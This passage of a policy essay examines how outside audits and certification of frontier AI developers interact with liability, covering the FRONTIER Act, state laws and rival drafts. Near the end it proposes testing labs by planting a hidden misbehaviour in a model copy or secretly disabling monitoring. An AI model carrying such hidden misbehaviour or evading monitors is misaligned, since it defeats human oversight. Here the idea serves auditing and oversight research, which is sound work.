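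Critics reply that giving certified developers a defence against liability removes their main reason to take care. Even a large developer may be unable to pay for the damage from the largest disasters, and a defence would further weaken its reason to prevent them. Certifiers who compete for paying clients may become lenient to attract them. A certificate that carried over to later versions of a model would create the same problem as the legal protection of modified medical devices.

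The worked example from the economic models helps show when each side is right. A developer working alone left a residual risk of 0.10, and an examiner who caught half of the remaining faults reduced it to 0.075. Suppose that certification by this examiner also gives the developer a defence that defeats 60% of claims. The developer then searches much less, and its chance of finding the fault falls from 0.25 to 0.1. The residual risk is now 0.09, which is lower than with no certification but higher than with certification and no defence.

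The defence therefore lowers the risk only if the developer would not have sought certification without it. Certification is worth 6.25 to the developer without the defence, because the examiner catches faults that would have cost it damages, and 11.2 with the defence. If certification costs 8, the developer seeks it only because of the defence, and the risk falls from 0.10 to 0.09. If it costs 5, the developer would have sought it anyway, and the defence raises the risk from 0.075 to 0.09. If the law required certification but offered no defence, the risk would be 0.075 in both cases.

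The case for rewarding developers with reduced liability is therefore strongest where a legislature can't make the check compulsory. Illinois made an audit compulsory without a single vote against in its House, which suggests that legislatures don't always have to offer reduced liability to get oversight passed. But the Illinois audit demands much less than certification would, and developers might resist a compulsory judgement on the safety of their models far more strongly.

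Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability under the Act if it discovers its own violation through certain methods, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A violation found through internal review also qualifies if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

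The Texas defence rewards a company for looking for faults, whereas SB 813 would have rewarded it for passing an outside check. But the defence applies only when the state's attorney general enforces that Act. It does not protect a company from an injured person who sues for negligence, and a bill in another state that copied the wording would have the same limit. The defence may therefore do little to encourage or undermine vigilance.

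U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have given AI developers immunity from many claims over errors by tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use. To qualify, developers would have had to publish technical details about the tools, but the bill would not have required an outsider to check the tools or the published details.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal would require outside checks and doesn't appear to give developers immunity. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four more sponsors from both parties (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

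*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills cleared by committee had reached the House floor. Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two outside checks. The first is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. But a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which makes it harder to pass with one that requires little. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

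The second check applies only to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) estimates that there are about five. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Under the bill, the measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to judge whether the risk is acceptable, not just confirm that the developer had followed a procedure.

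Even so, the developer wouldn't need a favourable report to release a model. A verifier would report at least every six months, and within a week if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. After a regular report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about any recommended corrections. It could be fined for withholding information or failing to respond. The bill's list of violations doesn't include releasing a model that the verifier considers inadequately protected, though later regulations might add to the developer's duties.

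Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that reached that conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The orders could also cover a lab's internal use of a model.

Several of these features should limit crowding out. A favourable finding doesn't last, so developers would still fear losing it after release. The government could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers remeasured pollution after the auditors' visits in Gujarat. And a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

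But catastrophes are rare, so they won't quickly reveal which verifiers are lenient. Suppose models checked by a strict verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those checked by a lenient one have a 2% chance. The lenient verifier would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for the strict one. The government would have to find lenient verifiers mainly by repeating their work, and the Canary Institute notes that the bill provides no funding for the new office.

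### Immunity for the verifier

The FRONTIER Act does broadly shield the verifier from liability. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could therefore recover nothing from the verifier, however badly the verifier had done its job.

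Without this immunity, few organisations might be willing to become verifiers. A small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a disaster that costs billions. After a failure, victims often sue whoever can still pay, as TÜV Rheinland and DuPont found. The immunity also leaves the developer, which has the most control over the model, as the main target for lawsuits.

However, a verifier with immunity would have less to lose from a careless report, so its main reasons to be thorough would be its licence and its reputation. Immunity for the verifier still threatens vigilance less than immunity for the developer would, because a developer that remains liable has a reason to look for problems a careless verifier might miss.

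Employees are another possible source of warnings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. The Canary Institute reads the bill slightly differently. It says that any member of the public could report an incident confidentially, but that nothing in the bill would stop a lab from firing an employee who did. The June draft included protection against such firings, and the Illinois law provides it for staff who work on serious risks.

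| Law or bill | What outsiders would check | Does passing reduce liability for damages? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer follows the rules on safety frameworks | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | No pass is available |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The riskiest models of companies that signed the code | No, though a court may consider compliance |
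| California SB 813 (2025) | AI models and applications submitted for certification | Yes, through an affirmative defence |
| FRONTIER Act | Whether developers follow their frameworks, and whether the largest ones' safety measures are adequate | Apparently not, but verifiers get immunity |

### Rival drafts

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have evaluators periodically assess both a lab and its frontier models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, such as the release of a biological weapon, they would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

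These evaluators would only have to register, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a licence that the government can revoke. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act has a similar threshold for harm but would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

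The difference matters for vigilance because, in the model by Henry and colleagues, a company that fears a withdrawal order gathers more evidence before launch. Companies would fear such an order less if the government could rarely issue it in time. But a stricter legal test does protect developers from arbitrary or politically motivated orders. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

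Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have considered a legal duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable precautions whether or not an evaluator had asked for them, so passing a test would not be enough to meet the duty. The strength of the incentive would depend on who could enforce it. If only a federal agency could, a developer would mainly fear fines, but if injured people could also sue, the cost of a breach would grow with the harm.

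Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another proposal, a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for catastrophic risks. If Congress combined easier lawsuits with compulsory verification, developers would face both pressures that Horvath considers necessary for medical device makers.

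### State AI laws and claims for damages

Much of the argument over these federal bills concerns preemption, which could take two forms. A federal law could displace state AI statutes, such as the Illinois audit requirement, but still let people sue for negligence. It could also block those lawsuits, as the device law does for products with premarket approval. Displacing the statutes changes who does the checking, but if developers can't be sued either, they lose much of their financial reason to look for risks the check misses.

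The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill soon, federal audits could replace the Illinois ones before the first Illinois audit was due.

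The summary also says that the bill preserves "generally applicable laws", which should include the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. But *Riegel* suggests that such a phrase may not protect every claim under those laws. The patient's side cited a Food and Drug Administration regulation that exempted state requirements of general applicability, and the Supreme Court still held that a damages verdict would be a forbidden state requirement. An exemption in a statute would carry more weight than one in an agency's regulation, but a developer could still argue that it doesn't cover every claim.

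Claims over missing warnings would probably be the easiest to block. If a lab published everything the federal rules required about a model, a victim might still argue that it should have disclosed more about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The lab could reply that a verdict against it would create a new state transparency obligation, much as Monsanto argued successfully about its labels. A claim that the lab should have built better safeguards would be harder to block, because safeguards aren't among the three areas.

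The other proposals leave similar uncertainty. The Senate draft and Anthropic's would both override state AI laws, though Anthropic told Stanciuc's outlet that its draft's wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The Canary Institute warns that if a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules, the bill's ban on state rules might survive, leaving developers subject to neither set of rules.

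Congress could prevent most disputes over whether people can still sue under state law by adding one sentence that preserves state claims for damages, as it did for over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Developers could then have a single national set of audits and still be liable for dangers the auditors missed.

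## How to design approvals that keep developers looking

Keeping developers liable for damages after approval removes only one cause of crowding out. A developer that can still be sued may trust the examiner too much, prepare only for the examiner's tests, or stop employing people who could do the testing themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed proposals for auditing AI companies. Under its eight principles, auditors should cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, state how much confidence their findings deserve, see confidential information, keep their conclusions up to date, be independent experts, use rigorous methods and report clearly. Most of these principles would make auditors better at their job. Two also affect the developer's own effort. Auditors examining the whole company would check how managers decide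 on releases and who is responsible for safety, and because auditors would keep their conclusions up to date, the developer couldn't relax after passing.

Brundage and colleagues expect companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they know an outsider will check. But they mostly cite evidence of outsiders finding faults, which doesn't show that developers searched harder. For example, British and American government testers found problems that developers then fixed before release.

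The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a guide to eight factors that make assessment effective, warns in a point about liability that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It also cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

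### Approval as a minimum

A legislature can specify by statute that a favourable examination result is no defence against a claim for damages. The developer then still has to pay for a fault that both it and the examiner missed, so it still has a reason to look for faults. Shavell's model supports this design, because if compliance were a defence, the most dangerous companies would be the ones to cut back on precautions. The results for reclassified medical devices also support it, though less firmly.

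A developer that did everything the examiner asked could still lose before a jury, and fear of that might keep some useful models off the market, just as fear of lawsuits drove vaccine makers out in the 1980s. Courts can reduce this risk by treating a good examination result as evidence of care, as American law ordinarily allows already.

### A safety case lodged before the outside results

The developer could also have to finish its own safety work before it sees the outside results. Before the evaluators report, it would give a regulator a dated copy of its safety case, signed by a named executive, including the faults it had found and the hazards it hadn't tested. It would then have to complete its search without knowing whether anybody else had found the model safe, like the first searchers in Cymek's experiments, who did not slacken.

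Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. They also cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. An executive's signature might have a similar effect, but the executive has a stake in the product's success that an auditor shouldn't have. The executive also needs the authority to delay a release. In the experiment with teams of AI agents, the safety lead could change any part of the program. Britain's new building law requires clients to take steps to ensure that the people they appoint are competent.

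Some companies have already promised part of this. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six technology companies agreed at the White House in September 2026 to have an internal team check that their safety controls work. An outside auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive reports from both. If the internal team had to report first, it couldn't just adopt the auditor's conclusion.

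A safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's did. Keeping the evaluators' findings separate from the developer's also makes it harder for evaluators and staff to work together, and that collaboration is one advantage of having evaluators inside the company. A compromise would be to give evaluators the model, logs and technical documents from the start, but withhold the developer's conclusions until the evaluators have recorded their own first findings. This would also make them less likely to rely on the developer.

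### A charge for faults the developer missed

Once both sides have submitted their findings, the regulator can compare the two lists. It would penalize the developer for each serious fault that appears only on the evaluators' list, by fining it, delaying approval or publishing the number of such faults. The developer would face no extra penalty for faults it had listed itself. In the worked example from the economic models, the developer searched harder than it would have alone only when the penalty for getting caught was greater than its loss from releasing the fault.

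Developers may currently face little penalty when an auditor finds a problem they missed. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before auditors publish. That is good for safety, but it also gives developers less reason to search for problems themselves.

Researchers don't seem to have tested a charge for missed faults at AI companies. The most serious objection to one is that it would encourage labs to hide faults. Suppose a lab finds a fault that would cost $20 million to fix, evaluators would find it half the time, and the charge is $15 million. Leaving lawsuits aside, listing the fault costs the lab $20 million, while hiding it costs $17.5 million on average, because the lab pays for both the repair and the charge half the time and nothing otherwise. Now suppose the charge rises to $60 million when investigators can prove that the lab knew, which they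 can do in half the cases where evaluators find the fault. Hiding it then costs $28.75 million on average, so the lab does better to list it.

A higher penalty for concealment therefore works only if investigators can find out what the lab knew. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and even bounties for whistleblowers. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

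Figueroa and colleagues showed that penalties can also discourage developers from investigating hazards they can't fix. Charging only for missed faults only partly solves this, since a developer that lists such a hazard may lose approval to release. The regulator could respond by allowing a limited release with extra safeguards when the developer brings the evidence itself. Developers might also list hundreds of vague hazards to avoid the charge, so a listed fault should count only if it is described precisely enough for someone else to reproduce.

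### Grading the developer's own tests

An examiner can check how well the developer searches for problems, as well as whether the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they spend months, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

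Rerunning a developer's tests shows whether it did them properly, but it may have chosen the wrong tests. Planted faults are a better test of whether the developer would catch a real problem. Evaluators could train a copy of the model to misbehave in some hidden way and give it to the developer's safety team, or secretly disable part of a monitoring system, and see whether the team noticed. Douglass and colleagues planted errors in their simulation to measure how well nurses checked medicines, and airports test screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

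Planting faults could detect the kind of decline in attention that Cymek's circuit-board experiment found among students, even though they spent as long as ever on each picture. It also gives a lab a reason to keep people who can find faults. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and a team that knows it is being tested may look harder than usual. The lab must also keep the copy with the planted faults away from users.

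A reliable grade needs many planted faults. If a team finds 15 out of 20, its true success rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. A regulator would learn little by comparing that team with another that found 13.

### Tests the developer can't predict

Developers are less likely to concentrate on the evaluators' tests if they don't know what those tests will be. The regulator could announce the broad hazards in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but keep the individual tests secret. Evaluators could also choose one more hazard to test after the developer has submitted its safety case, so that neglecting any area carries some risk.

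Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where companies can't watch or influence the tests. Companies would promise not to look at, keep or train on the test material without permission. Auditors could add distinctive markers to the material to help them detect later whether a model had trained on it.

Random workplace inspections in California did reduce injuries, but the unpredictable part was which workplaces the agency chose, not which hazards its inspectors looked for, so the evidence for secret tests is indirect. A secret test can also be a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Developers also can't fix a failure without seeing it, so evaluators have to reveal the tests that a model failed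 and write new ones for the next round, which takes time and money.

### Approvals that lapse when the model changes

Once a regulator grants approval, the developer no longer has to fear refusal, unless the approval can be withdrawn. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower status when one of these changes materially. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes.

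An approval that lapses keeps the developer under pressure after release and stops it from relying on an old result for a new model. The shorter delays for cancer drugs with provisional approval are weak evidence that such pressure works.

But "material change" has no agreed definition. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can make a model more dangerous, yet a lab may make such changes every week. Even one first-level audit a month would cost about $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, and each audit could take most of the month.

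A rule that cancels approval after any change could also make a lab hesitate to fix a fault it discovers in a released model. American drug makers can strengthen a warning at once and seek the regulator's approval afterwards. AI developers could have the same freedom for changes that only add protection.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for assigning and paying evaluators independently, since auditors there reported more honestly and the plants then polluted less. Independent evaluators are less likely to give an easy pass, so a developer has more reason to find faults in its system beforehand. This doesn't directly stop the developer from trusting the evaluator to find them.

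*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them between companies after a set period. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $10 million would buy up to ten second-level audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

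Evaluators can also face pressure from job ties and the hope of repeat work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The check also can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. A fund that assigns evaluators would weaken that motive only if the company couldn't turn them away.

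Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that make the models or own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision. Rotating evaluators also has a drawback, since each new one needs time to learn a lab's systems.

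### Stating what evaluators tested

Managers can't rely on a check if they know nobody made it. Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance, and what the auditors left out and why, including any refusal of access. For example, a first-level auditor might report that it found no evidence "within our three-week evaluation using API access" that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

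A finding can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds the main public model well controlled but misses an internal tool with wider permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may also behave differently when it can use tools over a long task, as the safety team in the opening example feared.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers could mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells assessments of AI systems, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards. But the danger is real, as shown by the Grenfell panels' certificate, which left its qualifications to later pages. The list of untested hazards therefore belongs on the first page, and the executive who signs the safety case could be required to say what the company has done about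 each one.

Narrow wording is easy to produce, but it makes a certificate less useful in advertising. Developers would also find it harder to argue in court that the approval covered a hazard on the list, which gives them another reason to test for that hazard.

### When a disaster would cost more than the company owns

Keeping developers liable does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them, because they can't lose more than their assets. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million, but a developer with $2 billion in assets expects to lose at most $20 million. That developer could afford a $100 million charge for missing the fault. If evaluators find half of the faults it misses, the expected charge is $50 million, which gives it much more reason to search than liability alone.

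That works only for faults that evaluators can find. For other faults, legislatures could make developers buy insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends this over certifiers whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. An insurer that sets premiums well would also charge a careless developer more long before any disaster.

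But some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a limit. A backstop would help victims, but it would also relieve developers of the largest losses, so it would encourage care only if safer developers paid less for the backstop.

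### Rewards and partial protection

Developers may refuse to join a voluntary scheme that offers them only scrutiny. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom proposes that courts presume a verified company has met a heightened standard of care unless the other side shows otherwise. Connecticut enacted a milder version in 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help companies in court but not fully shield them.

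Other rewards for accepting audits don't weaken liability. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports Brundage's view that big businesses may demand audits of the models they buy. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower insurance premiums, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for areas such as health and defence. These rewards matter less to a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which isn't focused on selling to businesses. The six companies at the White House promised outside audits without legal protection in return, but nobody can enforce the promise.

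If a legislature still has to offer some protection, it can limit that protection to the hazards and the model version that evaluators examined. A developer that hid or ignored a known risk should lose it. Michigan's drug law had a similar exception for fraud, but patients could hardly use it because only the federal government could establish the fraud. An AI law should therefore let the court hearing the injured person's claim decide whether the developer hid or ignored a risk, and make the developer prove that it disclosed what it knew.

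A rule about known risks can reward ignorance, or lead a company's lawyers to tell engineers not to write down their worries. To prevent this, the developer should also lose protection if it skipped tests it promised in its safety case. Disputes over what a company knew would be slow and expensive, which is one argument for offering no protection where the legislature can make the check compulsory.

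Brundage and colleagues take no general position on liability shields, but warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented, even with the best available methods. Shielding developers in those cases would do less harm to their vigilance, since searching more would rarely have helped.

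### Measuring crowding out at AI labs

Labs could start by recording how many staff hours they spend testing for each hazard. They would also need to record computing time, because AI agents can do some of the testing. Auditors at the second level of assurance would already see testing logs and records of how a lab divides its computing power, so they could check these figures without much extra access.

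The second figure to track is the share of serious faults that the lab found first, because hours don't measure attention. The dated lists in the safety cases would supply this figure and a rough estimate of residual risk. In the earlier example, the lab already knew about eight of the ten faults that outsiders found. If the lab's own list has 40 faults, there are probably about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 42, so about eight remain undiscovered. The true number is higher if both sides tend to find the same easy faults.

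A fall in either figure after audits begin could have other causes, such as a tighter budget or better outsiders. Introducing the audits in stages would help separate their effect from these other causes. The FRONTIER Act's strictest check would cover only about five companies, too few for a convincing comparison between them, but a regulator could stagger the audits by hazard within each company. With five companies and six hazards, the regulator could start auditing 15 of the 30 combinations, picked at random, in the first year and the rest in the second.

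Suppose average testing time falls from 1,000 hours to 800 for the hazards that outsiders have begun to audit, and rises from 1,000 to 1,100 for the others. The estimated effect of the audits is a fall of 300 hours. But some of that difference may come from labs moving testers from audited hazards to unaudited ones. If a lab moves 100 hours, the gap between the two groups grows by 200 hours even though the lab's total testing time hasn't changed. Researchers would also need to check each lab's total, and plant faults in both groups to see whether the remaining hours had become less effective.

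They would also need records from before the audits start. The first audits under the Illinois law are due from January 2028, so labs that start keeping these records now could have a full year of them by then. Evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so even those records would not show how the two companies behave without any outside check.
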